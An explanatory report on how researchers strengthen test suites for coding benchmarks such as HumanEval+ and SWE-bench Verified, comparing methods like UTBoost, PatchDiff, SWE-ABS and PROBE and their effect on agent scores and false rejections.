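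Ma and colleagues also used SAGA to produce training data. They ran it on 15,000 older problems and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the results. The model's tests reached a verifier accuracy of 29.1% on TCGBench-Lite. This beat every method in the table that didn't use SAGA, even though those methods used a much larger model.

### How few tests are enough?

If many tests catch the same bugs, a small selection should do nearly as well as the full suite. In *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) use linear algebra to put a limit on the number of tests needed. They make a grid with one row for each wrong program and one column for each test, and enter a 1 wherever a program fails a test. This is their example, with letters for the programs.

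| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Program B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The column for test 3 is the sum of the columns for tests 1 and 2, so test 3 adds no information about how these programs differ. The remaining three columns are independent, meaning that none can be calculated from the other two. The rank of the grid, which is the largest number of independent columns, is therefore 3.

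A subset of tests no larger than the grid's rank is enough to catch every program in the grid that the full suite catches. If a program passes as many independent tests as the rank, its row has a 0 in each of those columns. Every other column is a linear combination of those columns, so the row has a 0 there too, which means the program passes the remaining tests.

The rank is only an upper limit. In the example, tests 3 and 4 alone catch all four programs. Test 3 is the most useful single test for grading the programs, even though it is redundant for telling them apart.

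For most of the contest problems Luo and colleagues examined, the rank was below 20, and for a few it was close to 30. So a couple of dozen well-chosen tests are usually enough for the wrong programs in their grids. But a new wrong program might fail only on a test left out of the selection, or on an input nobody has generated.

Luo and colleagues also used the grid to show that common, easy bugs inflate detection rates. They dropped programs that failed more than 80% of the official tests, then chose a set of wrong programs for each problem whose failures overlapped as little as possible. On a sample of 100 problems, one method of generating tests with Claude Sonnet 4 caught nearly 100% of all the wrong programs but just over half of the chosen ones. The chosen programs are deliberately hard to catch, so the lower figure doesn't estimate how often the method would catch a typical mistake.

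They then varied the number of tests from one to five times each problem's rank. Doubling the number brought the largest gain, and results generally began to level off between three and five times the rank. A fivefold increase is too small to show whether hundreds more tests would catch the rarer bugs.

### Choosing 16 tests out of 764

Liu and colleagues faced the practical version of this question with HumanEval+, whose 764 tests per task take a long time to run. They reduced the suites with a greedy method for the set cover problem, which asks for the smallest group of sets that together contain every item on a list:

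1. List the requirements that the full suite meets, such as every branch of the reference solution that it executes.
2. Choose the test that meets the most requirements.
3. Cross those requirements off the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

The result depends on which requirements are on the list. Liu and colleagues tried branches of the reference solution, program mutants, and wrong programs written by language models. A mutant is a copy of the reference solution with one deliberate fault, such as "<" changed to "≤", and a test meets the requirement if the mutant fails it. When they evaluated a model, they left its own wrong programs off the list, since nobody would have those for a new model.

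The table shows the effect on GPT-4's score. The full suite rejects 20 of GPT-4's programs that HumanEval's original tests accept, and the last column shows how many of these each smaller suite also rejects. The test counts include the original tests.

| Tests chosen to match | Tests per task | GPT-4's score | Extra rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original tests only) | 9.6 | 88.4% | 0 of 20 |
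| Branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% | 4 of 20 |
| Program mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% | 9 of 20 |
| Other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 78.7% | 16 of 20 |
| All three | 16.1 | 78.0% | 17 of 20 |
| Full suite | 764 | 76.2% | 20 of 20 |

The combined selection found 17 of the 20 with only six or seven additional tests per task. For several weaker models, including StarCoder and the 6-billion-parameter CodeGen, it gave the same score as the full suite.

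Other models' wrong programs were by far the best guide, probably because models make similar mistakes on the same task. Branch coverage was the worst. The original tests already execute most branches, so this rule gives little reason to add more. Mutants are a stricter criterion, but swapping one comparison for another doesn't reproduce a mistake like the sorting bug in task 58.

The small suite saves time only after someone has generated the large one and run many wrong programs on it. It also reflects the mistakes of models from 2023. The small suite missed three wrong programs from GPT-4, the strongest model in the comparison, and later models may make mistakes that the older models didn't.

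The same idea can be applied while a model is learning to write tests. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) samples tests from one model, and these tend to cluster around the most likely inputs. It removes repeated inputs, then removes any test that every candidate program passes or fails just as it did a test already kept. Such a test adds no information about the current candidates, although it might distinguish between other programs.

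### What full branch coverage missed

Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026) give further evidence against relying on coverage in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*. They asked 24 language models to write post-conditions for 40 tasks adapted from HumanEval. A post-condition is a function that decides whether an output is right for a given input, much like a checker. Each model made ten attempts per task, and an attempt counted as correct if it agreed with a reference post-condition on every test.

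The researchers wrote 603 tests for the post-conditions by hand, and these executed every branch of each task's reference program. They then added 1,662 tests with two automatic tools. Pynguin generated inputs, and Poodle made mutants of the reference programs. A good post-condition should reject the mutants' wrong outputs. Of the solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that had passed the handwritten tests, 32 (9.6%) failed at least one generated test.

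Not all of these failures are clear mistakes. One task describes a simple cipher that shifts letters and digits and replaces each run of spaces with a dash. Some of Claude's attempts failed only one test, whose input was a vertical tab, a rarely used control character. The reference post-condition requires the tab to stay unchanged because it isn't technically a space, while Claude's versions treated it as a space and required a dash. Prasetya and colleagues accept that the description was arguably ambiguous.

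The example also shows a general weakness of measuring coverage on a reference program. If the reference has no separate branch for tabs, a test suite can cover it completely without including a tab, even though the program being tested may handle tabs differently from spaces.

Coverage can be more useful for comparing test generators. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 models write more than 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods that had once contained real bugs. The models saw the corrected code, and a test counted as detecting the bug if it passed on the corrected version and failed on the faulty one. Models whose tests had higher average branch coverage also detected more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. The correlation was the same for mutation score, the share of deliberately altered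 versions of a program that the tests catch.

These results rest on only 13 data points, which include two models tested both with and without extended reasoning. Among suites written by the same model, the correlation between coverage and bug detection was typically below 0.2. Coverage may therefore help a dataset builder choose a model to write tests, but it is a poor guide to which of that model's suites are strong. The number of tests was no better. Its correlation with bug detection was about 0.4 across models, which was not statistically significant, and was weaker within each model.

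When Zhao and colleagues showed the models the faulty code instead, coverage was only weakly related to bug detection even across models. One of the Java methods should report that two pieces of text are equal if they contain the same characters, even when they are stored as different types. The faulty version returned "false" for two copies of "abc" stored as different types. A model shown this version wrote a test that required "false". The test executes the faulty line and so counts towards coverage, but it passes on the faulty version and fails on the corrected one.

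## How are tests for bug fixes in real repositories strengthened?

Researchers strengthen tests for bug fixes by having language models write new tests, with the developers' own fix as the reference solution. Contest problems have a fixed input format and often hundreds of accepted solutions, but users describe a bug in a large codebase in ordinary language, and the project usually accepts only one fix. Each test is code that sets up objects and calls the project's functions, so random changes to it would mostly produce tests that don't run.

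### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Each SWE-bench task comes from a pull request, a change that someone proposed to a project on GitHub and that its maintainers accepted. The pull request contains the fix, or reference patch, along with new or edited tests. A model receives what a maintainer would have seen, as Epoch AI puts it: the codebase before the fix and the description of the issue. It doesn't see the tests. The benchmark then grades the model's patch as follows:

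1. Apply the model's patch to the old codebase.
2. Add the test changes from the pull request.
3. Run the test files that the pull request changed.
4. Accept the patch if it passes every FAIL_TO_PASS test for the bug and every PASS_TO_PASS test for existing features.

These tests can miss ordinary mistakes. In django-10973, a task from the web framework Django, the framework has to start a command-line program for PostgreSQL databases and give it the database password through an environment variable, a named setting that one program passes to another. Environment variables must be text, so the reference patch first converts the password to a string. The developers' test uses only passwords that are already strings. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) counted 25 patches by AI agents that passed without making the conversion. A test that sets the password to the number 123456 exposes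 the omission.

The developers had little reason to write such a test. They needed to confirm that one patch, which they could read, did its job, and for that a test only has to distinguish the code before the fix from the code after it. SWE-bench uses the same test to judge many patches from agents that have never seen the fix, and each of those can go wrong in its own way. (Tests written to validate one specific change can also be too strict for other solutions, as OpenAI points out.)

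Most of the research uses SWE-bench Verified, the 500 tasks that OpenAI kept after hiring 93 developers to screen the original SWE-bench. The developers looked for vague issue descriptions and for tests that were too specific or unrelated to the issue. This screening protects correct patches from unfair rejection, but it doesn't make the tests better at catching wrong ones.

Some wrong patches pass SWE-bench even though the project's existing tests would catch them, because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran each project's whole test suite on 877 patches, written by three agents, that had passed SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the reference patch passed. One made Django encode session data in an older format, but apparently in a way that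 Django's own decoding function couldn't read. The test it failed was in a file that the pull request hadn't changed. Running every test file is an easy improvement, although the researchers had to ignore tests of coding conventions, such as one that checks for stray spaces at the ends of lines.

### Asking a model for more tests

The first screening for weak tests was manual. In 2024, researchers read the patches that one agent, SWE-Agent running GPT-4, had used to pass the original SWE-bench. They considered about a quarter of the patches suspicious because the tests were too weak to catch a wrong or incomplete fix. For a third, the issue report or its comments had given away the solution. Reading patches doesn't strengthen the tests, so it has to be repeated for every new agent.

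*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to write additional tests. A whole codebase is too long to show the model at once, so UTBoost narrows the search in stages. The model picks three files from a list, then functions and classes from an outline of those files, then the lines where new tests would fit. It writes 61 versions of the new tests for each task, most of them at settings that make its output more varied. UTBoost then runs the tests on the reference patch and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests. If the results differ, two researchers examine the case.

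One task, from the statistical charting library seaborn, asked for a curve-fitting function to handle missing values in its two data columns, x and y. In the developers' test, both columns had missing values. An agent's patch removed the missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then had different lengths. It passed the developers' test but failed UTBoost's, in which only x had a missing value. The patch also pairs the wrong numbers when x and y each lack one value in different rows, because the columns still have the same length.

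UTBoost found 36 tasks with weak tests across SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset. It also identified 345 wrong patches that the two benchmarks had accepted. The new tests found some of these, and Yu and colleagues found the rest by correcting a fault in the program that reads test results from SWE-bench's logs. When a log entry ran over two lines, the program could read a comment such as "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. The table shows how many wrong patches each correction found, with some patches counted in both rows.

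| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| New tests | 170 | 92 |
| Corrected log reader | 64 | 79 |
| Total without repeats | 176 | 169 |

On SWE-bench Verified, nearly half of the wrong patches were found only because the log reader had been corrected. The new tests revealed weaknesses in just 26 of the 500 tasks. Later work strongly suggests that this number is low because UTBoost missed most of the gaps, not because the other tasks had adequate tests.

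### Tests that tell two patches apart

UTBoost asks for tests of the issue in general, and many of these repeat what the developers' tests already check. PatchDiff, the tool that Wang and colleagues built for their study, shows the model one agent's patch next to the reference patch and asks for a test on which they differ. It applies differential testing to whole codebases in these steps:

1. Find functions that the developers' tests call directly and that lead to code changed by either patch.
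2. Choose up to ten of them, preferring those with the fewest calls between the function and the changed code.
3. For each function, have GPT-4o mini write ten test files that should pass with one patch and fail with the other.
4. If a file doesn't separate the patches and has tests that fail with both, let the model repair it, up to twice.
5. Run each promising test 20 times with each patch. Keep it if it always passes with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

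For example, SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, raises an error when a user tries to create a point with imaginary coordinates. A bug made it also raise an error for ordinary points such as (1, 2) when automatic evaluation was off. The reference patch corrected the check for imaginary numbers, while an agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. Both patches passed the original tests because both allow (1, 2). PatchDiff generated a test that tries to create a point with the imaginary coordinate *i* while evaluation is off. This should raise an error, but it doesn't with the agent's patch.

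The general-purpose test generators Pynguin and CoverUp found no differences on 133 patches that they could in principle handle, while PatchDiff found a difference for 56 of them. Pynguin crashed on most of the patches, and CoverUp often failed to set up what the project needed, such as a database.

PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. This figure is easy to misread. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, cite it as the share of patches that are incorrect, but a patch can differ from the developers' fix without being wrong. Wang and colleagues checked 77 of the 260 by hand:

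| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 (28.6%) |
| Correct | 4 (5.2%) |
| Uncertain | 51 (66.2%) |

They extended these shares to all 260 patches and added 23 that had failed the full developer tests but that PatchDiff had not flagged. On that basis, they estimated that 11.0% of the accepted patches were wrong, which would inflate the agents' scores by about 6.4 percentage points. If every uncertain patch were also wrong, the share would be about 31%.

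Closer inspection wouldn't necessarily settle the uncertain cases, because the issue often doesn't specify the correct behavior. In one task, the charting library Matplotlib crashed when a user saved a figure to a file, because it couldn't save the canvas on which it draws the figure. The issue specifies only that the crash should stop. An agent's patch discards the canvas, so the figure has none when the user loads it again, whereas the reference patch keeps the canvas accessible.

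PatchDiff helps investigate existing patches. Adding its tests to the benchmark can also catch similar mistakes later, but PatchDiff can only generate each test after an agent has made the mistake.

### Writing wrong patches on purpose

SWE-ABS has a model deliberately make mistakes in advance, and it adds tests in two stages. The first stage adds tests for code that the developers' tests don't run, and the second adds tests for wrong behaviour that those tests miss even when they run the code.

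SWE-ABS uses program slicing to decide which code matters. A slice contains the lines that affect a chosen line or depend on it. Suppose a patch changes the line that calculates the tax on an order. The slice includes the earlier line that looks up the tax rate and the later line that adds the tax to the total, but not the line that prints the customer's name. SWE-ABS looks for these connections only within the same function or class, which keeps slices short but misses effects elsewhere in the project.

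The full procedure is as follows:

1. Give GPT-5 the issue, the reference patch and the developers' tests, and have it write further tests. It can run them and revise them until the reference patch passes.
2. Find the slice around the reference patch and run the tests. If they miss any lines in the slice, tell the model which ones and have it extend the tests.
3. Have the model write a program mutant, here a patch that handles the issue wrongly but still passes every test so far. It can revise the mutant several times, and SWE-ABS makes at most two per task.
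4. Ask three language models whether the mutant really behaves differently from the reference patch in a way that matters to the issue, and take the majority's answer.
5. If it does, have the model write a test that the reference patch passes and the mutant fails.

Step 4 is needed because a model sometimes describes a bug but doesn't put it in the code. In one case, it described how its mutant mishandled the grid lines on a chart, but the code differed from the reference patch only by a missing comment. The automatic labels agreed with human labels on 98 of 100 sampled mutants.

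One useful mutant comes from a task in the astronomy library Astropy. The task was to make Astropy ignore capitalization when reading data files in which "NO" stands for a missing value. The reference patch accepts the word in any capitalization, while the mutant accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No". The mutant passed because the tests contained only the first two forms, but it would fail a test with "No".

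#### What the new tests rejected

Yu and colleagues ran the strengthened tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 best agents on SWE-bench Verified, all of which had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. On 251 of the 500 tasks, at least one previously passing patch failed. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the average score fell by 14.6 percentage points. The researchers obtained these figures after correcting tests that were tied too closely to the reference patch.

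All 30 agents changed rank, and the first fell to fifth. Their original scores ranged from 70.4% to 78.8%, a spread of only 42 tasks, so fairly small corrections are enough to reorder them.

The next table shows how much each part of the method contributed.

| Tests added | Tasks where a passing patch now fails | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| First round only (step 1) | 190 | 10.3 points |
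| With tests for missed lines (step 2) | 198 | 11.3 points |
| With tests against mutants (steps 3 to 5) | 251 | 14.6 points |

Most of the effect came from the first round. Slicing and coverage then added only eight affected tasks, which fits the weak results for coverage on shorter programs, and the mutants added 53. UTBoost's tests affected only 10 tasks when the same researchers counted them the same way. UTBoost had used GPT-4o without showing it the reference patch or letting it run its tests. The improvement over UTBoost is probably due more to a stronger model that had more information and could correct its tests than to slicing and mutants.

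SWE-ABS costs more per task than UTBoost, at $2.50 compared with $1.60, because it uses about twice as much text. But its total cost divided by the number of tasks it affected is lower, at $4.98 compared with $80 for UTBoost.

The researchers also examined 100 of the rejected patches and sorted them by the cause of the failure:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong logic | 46% |
| Incomplete fix | 29% |
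| Wrong type of data, such as a number in place of a string | 13% |
| Mishandled boundary case, such as an empty list | 12% |

One of the logic errors involved a button in Django's administration pages that saves a copy of a record. Django showed the button to users who had permission to change records, although saving a copy adds a new record. The reference patch checks for permission to add records instead. An agent's patch required both permissions, so a user who could add records but not change them still didn't see the button. The original tests didn't include such a user.

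The exact percentages depend on judgement, since two people sorting patches into these categories won't always agree. The agreement score was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Still, about three quarters of the failures involved faulty logic or an unfinished fix. Fewer involved inputs at the edge of the permitted range, which are easy to generate by mutation.

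#### A harder benchmark and another model

SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its value for comparing leading models. *The SWE-bench Reliability Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped publishing scores on it in February 2026, after finding flawed tests and evidence that leading models had seen the tasks in training. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 96.2%. It therefore matters whether newer benchmarks have the same weakness.

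Yu and colleagues tried SWE-ABS on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which is harder than SWE-bench Verified and includes Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. For 97 of the tasks (64.7%), at least one previously accepted patch failed the new tests, and the average score fell by 16.5 points. The researchers call this comparable to the 14.6-point drop on SWE-bench Verified, but it is considerably larger relative to the scores. The best agent solved only 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro, so the new tests probably removed over a third of a typical agent's score there, compared with about a fifth on SWE-bench Verified.

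The method doesn't seem to depend on GPT-5. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the openly available model GLM-4.7 produced tests that affected 31 tasks, the same number as with GPT-5. Scores fell by an average of 15.9 points, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5, so GLM-4.7's tests caught fewer wrong patches per task. The two models may also have found gaps in different tasks.

### Looking for the gaps first

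PROBE (Li et al., April 2026, later revised) reverses part of this order by first making wrong variants of the reference patch and running the developers' original tests on them. A wrong variant that passes reveals a gap in those tests, and PROBE writes new tests only for such gaps.

It makes the variants in two ways. One applies 32 standard changes, such as replacing "and" with "or" or making a condition always false. The other shows GPT-5 mini the issue, the reference patch and the tests, and asks for a plausible mistake that the tests would miss. The two approaches gave very different results on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified:

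| | Standard changes | Changes by GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Variants that passed the original tests | 209 | 1,915 |
| Tasks with at least one such variant | 50 (10%) | 380 (76%) |

Together they found gaps in 385 tasks, or 77%. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found with HumanEval+ that mistakes by language models guided the choice of tests better than mechanical changes did. The 77% is probably somewhat too high, because PROBE uses automatic checks to remove variants that behave just like the reference patch, and the checks may have missed a few. It also includes gaps that a model could find by looking for them, whether or not any agent had made the corresponding mistake.

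Li and colleagues examined 77 of the affected tasks to see why the tests had missed the variants. In 43 tasks, the tests used too few inputs. In 15, they ran only some of the paths through the code that the patch had changed. In 13, they ran the right code but checked too little of the result. For example, a fix to a Django tool that splits a long list into pages was supposed to return page objects, but the test converted everything to plain lists before comparing, so it couldn't detect whether the objects were there. In the remaining 6, the tests didn't account for the environment in which the program runs. The password task django-10973 was among them, this time because its test never started with a PGPASSWORD variable already set.

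For each gap, the model compares the variant with the reference patch and writes tests that the variant should fail. PROBE keeps a test only if the reference patch passes it and at least one surviving variant fails it. PROBE also rewrites the reference patch without changing its behaviour, for instance by renaming variables or replacing one kind of loop with another. A test that fails on a rewritten version must depend on irrelevant details, so PROBE drops it. A language model then screens the remaining tests for the same fault. These two checks removed 23% of the candidates and left 1,014 tests for 211 tasks. Many known gaps therefore still have no new test.

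One of PROBE's new tests covers two connected functions in Django. `escape()` replaces special characters with codes, and `urlize()` turns those codes back into characters before it processes web addresses. The issue asked for a different code for one character, so the reference patch changed both functions. An agent changed only `escape()` and passed, because the developers' test didn't call `urlize()`. PROBE's test passes a web address through both functions and checks the final result.

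### How far do the methods agree?

Li and colleagues ran their tests on the accepted patches of ten leading agents. The tests rejected 329 patches (about 8.5%) and lowered the agents' scores by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points. They repeated the whole procedure twice with similar results, and the average drop was between 6.2 and 7.1 points across the three runs. They also re-ran UTBoost with GPT-5 mini, and UTBoost rejected 129 patches.

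Seven of the agents had the same original score in the SWE-ABS study, which allows a direct comparison. The UTBoost column comes from the re-run by Li and colleagues.

| Agent | Original tests | UTBoost | PROBE | SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 75.6% | 72.4% | 62.2% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 75.4% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| EPAM | 76.8% | 74.6% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
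| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 73.4% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 74.6% | 69.0% | 61.8% |
| TRAE (earlier version) | 75.2% | 73.4% | 66.2% | 58.0% |
| Harness AI | 74.8% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 60.4% |

PROBE and SWE-ABS rank the seven agents in almost the same order. The only difference is that PROBE's first-place agent is third under SWE-ABS. Both methods move Atlassian's agent below ACoder and the earlier TRAE below Harness AI, reversing the original order of both pairs. Different teams generated the two sets of tests with different models, so the rankings would be unlikely to agree this well if the tests' rejections were mostly arbitrary. This agreement is better evidence for the new rankings than the number of agents that moved.

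SWE-ABS and PROBE give different estimates of how many patches are wrong, with scores 5.6 to 10.2 points lower under SWE-ABS. PROBE probably misses more wrong patches, because SWE-ABS uses a stronger model and writes new tests for every task, while PROBE writes them only where one of its variants has passed the existing tests. SWE-ABS may also reject more correct patches. Li and colleagues examined 66 of PROBE's rejections and considered all but one ambiguous case justified.

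PROBE and UTBoost together may still miss many wrong patches. Only 14 patches failed both methods' tests, although each method rejected well over a hundred. If both had found most of the wrong patches, the overlap would have been much larger. Some of UTBoost's rejections could be mistakes, though, because the original UTBoost study had two people review suspicious cases and an automatic re-run skips that step.

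### Scoring tests against a pool of patches

All these methods use the reference patch. A coding agent still working on a bug has no such patch, but it often writes tests to check its own attempts. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how good such tests are. Its benchmark, released in October 2026, has 619 tasks in ten programming languages and 82,579 patches collected from coding agents. The official tests accept 27,749 of these patches and reject the other 54,830, so an average task has about 45 correct patches and 89 incorrect ones.

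An agent writes a test suite for each task, and SWEPatchTest runs it on the original code, the reference patch and every collected patch. Earlier benchmarks for test suites mostly checked whether a suite fails on the buggy code and passes with the reference patch. *SWE-Mutation*, by Sun, Zhao and colleagues, adds deliberately wrong patches but has no collection of correct ones. A suite could therefore score well on *SWE-Mutation* even if it rejects every correct patch except the reference patch.

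The table gives results for four of the models. The second column is the share of tasks where the suite fails before the fix and passes with the reference patch. The last column is the share where the suite also judges every collected patch correctly.

| Model | Recognizes the reference patch | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | All verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
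| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol rejected more incorrect patches than any other model in the study, but it also rejected or failed to judge half of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8 was more balanced, rejecting 74.1% of incorrect patches and accepting 76.5% of correct ones. An agent that used GPT-5.6 Sol's tests to filter its own attempts would discard many correct patches.

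The last column is a very demanding measure, like the verifier accuracy that Ma and colleagues used to score SAGA, because one wrong verdict among about 134 patches fails the whole task. Lu and colleagues also left out tasks that were easy for most models. The figures of 6% to 9% therefore don't mean that over 90% of the suites are useless, and the differences between the top three models are too small to rank them. The acceptance and rejection rates are a better guide to how the tests would perform in practice.

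All the rates also depend on the official tests, which define what counts as correct. Lu and colleagues removed tasks whose official tests seemed weak or too specific, but some doubtful verdicts remain. One task concerns Caddy, a web server that crashed on startup if a setting listed more than one network address. GPT-5.6 Sol's suite ignored the order of the addresses, while the official tests check it, so the suite accepted a patch that counts as incorrect. The suite also required an error message if the list was empty, which the official tests don't, so it rejected a patch that counts as correct. The issue mentions neither the order nor an empty list. The official tests may be wrong, at least about the order.

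### What maintainers look for

A patch can work perfectly and still be unacceptable to the code's maintainers. The research organisation METR (2026) asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three projects in SWE-bench Verified, to review 296 patches by five AI models as they would in their normal work. Of these patches, 265 had passed SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch.

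The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted years earlier. They would have merged only 68% of them, evidently because reviewers differ in taste or standards have changed. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's result by 68%. For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Across all tasks, the models' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points lower when based on the maintainers' judgments than when based on the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

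The maintainers rejected some patches for not fixing the issue and others for fixing it but breaking something else. Stronger tests could catch both problems. But the maintainers also rejected working patches that were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which tests of a program's behaviour can't detect. The half that they rejected is therefore not an estimate of how many patches SWE-bench wrongly accepts as working.

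METR's comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because they had only one attempt, while a human contributor normally revises the patch after comments from the maintainers. METR thinks that better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The newest model it studied was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. On the study's 95 tasks, GPT-5 passed the tests 61 times and Claude Opus 4 passed 60 times, so SWE-bench would rate them almost equally, but the maintainers found GPT-5's code to be of substantially lower quality.

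## How often do strengthened tests reject correct programs?

A test suite that rejects every program has no false positives, so a low false positive rate means little until we know how many correct programs the suite rejects. In *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that adding tests to a suite can never enlarge the set of programs it accepts. Each new test may catch wrong programs, but it may also reject correct ones.

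Whether extra tests are worthwhile depends on how many of the programs are correct. Cai and colleagues found that running each CodeContests+ generator command five times instead of once caught another 3.3% of wrong programs but rejected another 1.8% of correct ones. If a weak model writes 100 programs and 30 are correct, the extra tests catch about 2.3 more wrong programs and reject about 0.6 more correct ones. If a strong model gets 90 right, they catch only 0.3 more wrong programs and reject 1.7 more correct ones. At these rates, once more than about 64% of the programs are correct, the extra tests reject more correct programs than they catch wrong ones.

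### Why correct programs fail

There are five main causes.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid input | Correct programs may behave differently on an input that the task rules out | A negative n in a sum from 1 to n |
| Wrong expected output | The reference solution has a bug | The date function that rejects the 31st of every month |
| Missing checker | An exact comparison accepts only one of several right answers | A quotient printed with more decimal places than the stored answer |
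| Tight time limit | A program with a suitable algorithm narrowly runs out of time | A Python program on an input sized for C++ |
| Overfitted test | The test demands details of the reference solution that the task never asked for | A particular function name or error message |

Overfitted tests are mainly a problem in repositories. A contest program only reads and prints text, so a test can't depend on what its functions are called. A repository test calls the project's code directly, so it may reject a correct fix that is organised differently from the developers' own. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed in their code from the developers' patches, and some changed a different part of the program.

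Few studies have measured how often generated tests reject individual correct patches. Wu and colleagues describe one in which researchers generated tests from developers' fixes for Java bugs and ran them on 638 patches already labelled correct or wrong. The tests rejected 274 of the 381 patches labelled wrong and 16 of the 257 labelled correct. The researchers examined those 16 and found that ten were wrong. The tests had wrongly rejected the other six, partly because of invalid inputs and peculiarities of the reference patches.

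The tests therefore rejected 6 of 247 correct patches, or 2.4%, assuming the remaining labels were right. Without the follow-up, the figure would have been 6.2%. The bugs were older and mostly simpler than those in SWE-bench, so the rate may not apply to the tests that language models now write for large codebases.

### The 53 tasks in SWE-ABS

SWE-ABS uses deliberately wrong patches to strengthen SWE-bench. It generates its tests with access to the reference patch, so overfitting is an obvious risk. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found that 53 had new tests tied to the reference patch. They revised or removed the faulty checks before calculating their main results.

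The 10.6% that they call a false negative rate is the share of tasks with a faulty test (53 of 500), not the share of correct patches that the tests reject, as Wu and colleagues explain. Suppose each of the 500 tasks has 20 correct patches. The false negative rate would be 0.53% if the overfitted tests rejected one correct patch in each of the 53 tasks, and 10.6% if they rejected all 20. The 10.6% figure also describes the tests before the repairs, so it doesn't show how many correct patches the final suite rejects.

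The 53 repaired tasks account for a disproportionate share of the final rejections. Without them, the new tests rejected 1,683 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. Including them raises the number of rejections to 2,184. The repaired tasks therefore contributed 501 rejections, or about 9.5 per task, compared with 3.8 per task for the other 447.

This may be because some tasks have more ways to go wrong, so detailed tests for them are more likely both to catch real mistakes and to include an irrelevant requirement. Some of the repaired tests may also still be too strict. Even if all 501 rejections were mistaken, the new tests would have rejected 15.2% of the patches instead of 19.8%, so most of the SWE-ABS result doesn't depend on these tasks.

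To estimate the false negative rate, reviewers would have to judge patches without knowing whether they passed the new tests. They could review separate random samples of the 2,184 rejected patches and the 8,857 that still pass. If 10% of the rejected patches and 90% of the others were correct, the new tests would have rejected about 218 of 8,190 correct patches, or 2.7%. Yu and colleagues examined 100 rejected patches, but their aim was to classify the errors. A complete estimate would also need correct patches that the original tests rejected, which the 11,041 patches don't include.

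Reviewers don't always agree on what counts as correct. In another study that Wu and colleagues describe, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judgments for each patch. All five judgments agreed for only 118 patches (62.4%).

### Two very different results for HardTests

Measurements on individual programs conflict for HardTests, a collection of contest problems with generated tests. The dataset's creators, He and colleagues, report that its tests accept between 91.7% and 96.5% of correct programs written by language models. Cai and colleagues, who built the rival dataset CodeContests-O, report 68.1%.

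| | He and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 1,253 from Codeforces and AtCoder for model-written programs, 800 from Codeforces for human ones | Drawn from CodeContests, which covers five contest sites |
| Programs | 10 per problem from each model, and 10 human submissions per problem | About 11 million human submissions across the full dataset, or roughly 900 per problem |
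| Languages | Human programs in Python, printed examples of model-written programs in C++ | CodeContests includes C++, Java and Python |
| Source of the verdicts | Codeforces and AtCoder's official tests | Labels in CodeContests, after removing programs that failed the public tests |
| Correct programs accepted | 91.7% to 96.5% for models, 93.0% for humans | 68.1% |
| Wrong programs rejected | Not given, since they report precision | 89.2% |

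The mix of programs probably isn't the main reason for the gap. He and colleagues obtained a recall of 93.0% on human submissions, and 89.4% even on the hardest group of problems. The two teams also got similar results for the original CodeContests tests, which accepted 85.2% of correct programs in one study and 86.0% to 89.6% in the other. If the submissions used by Cai and colleagues had been unusually slow or badly labelled, the original tests should have rejected more of them too.

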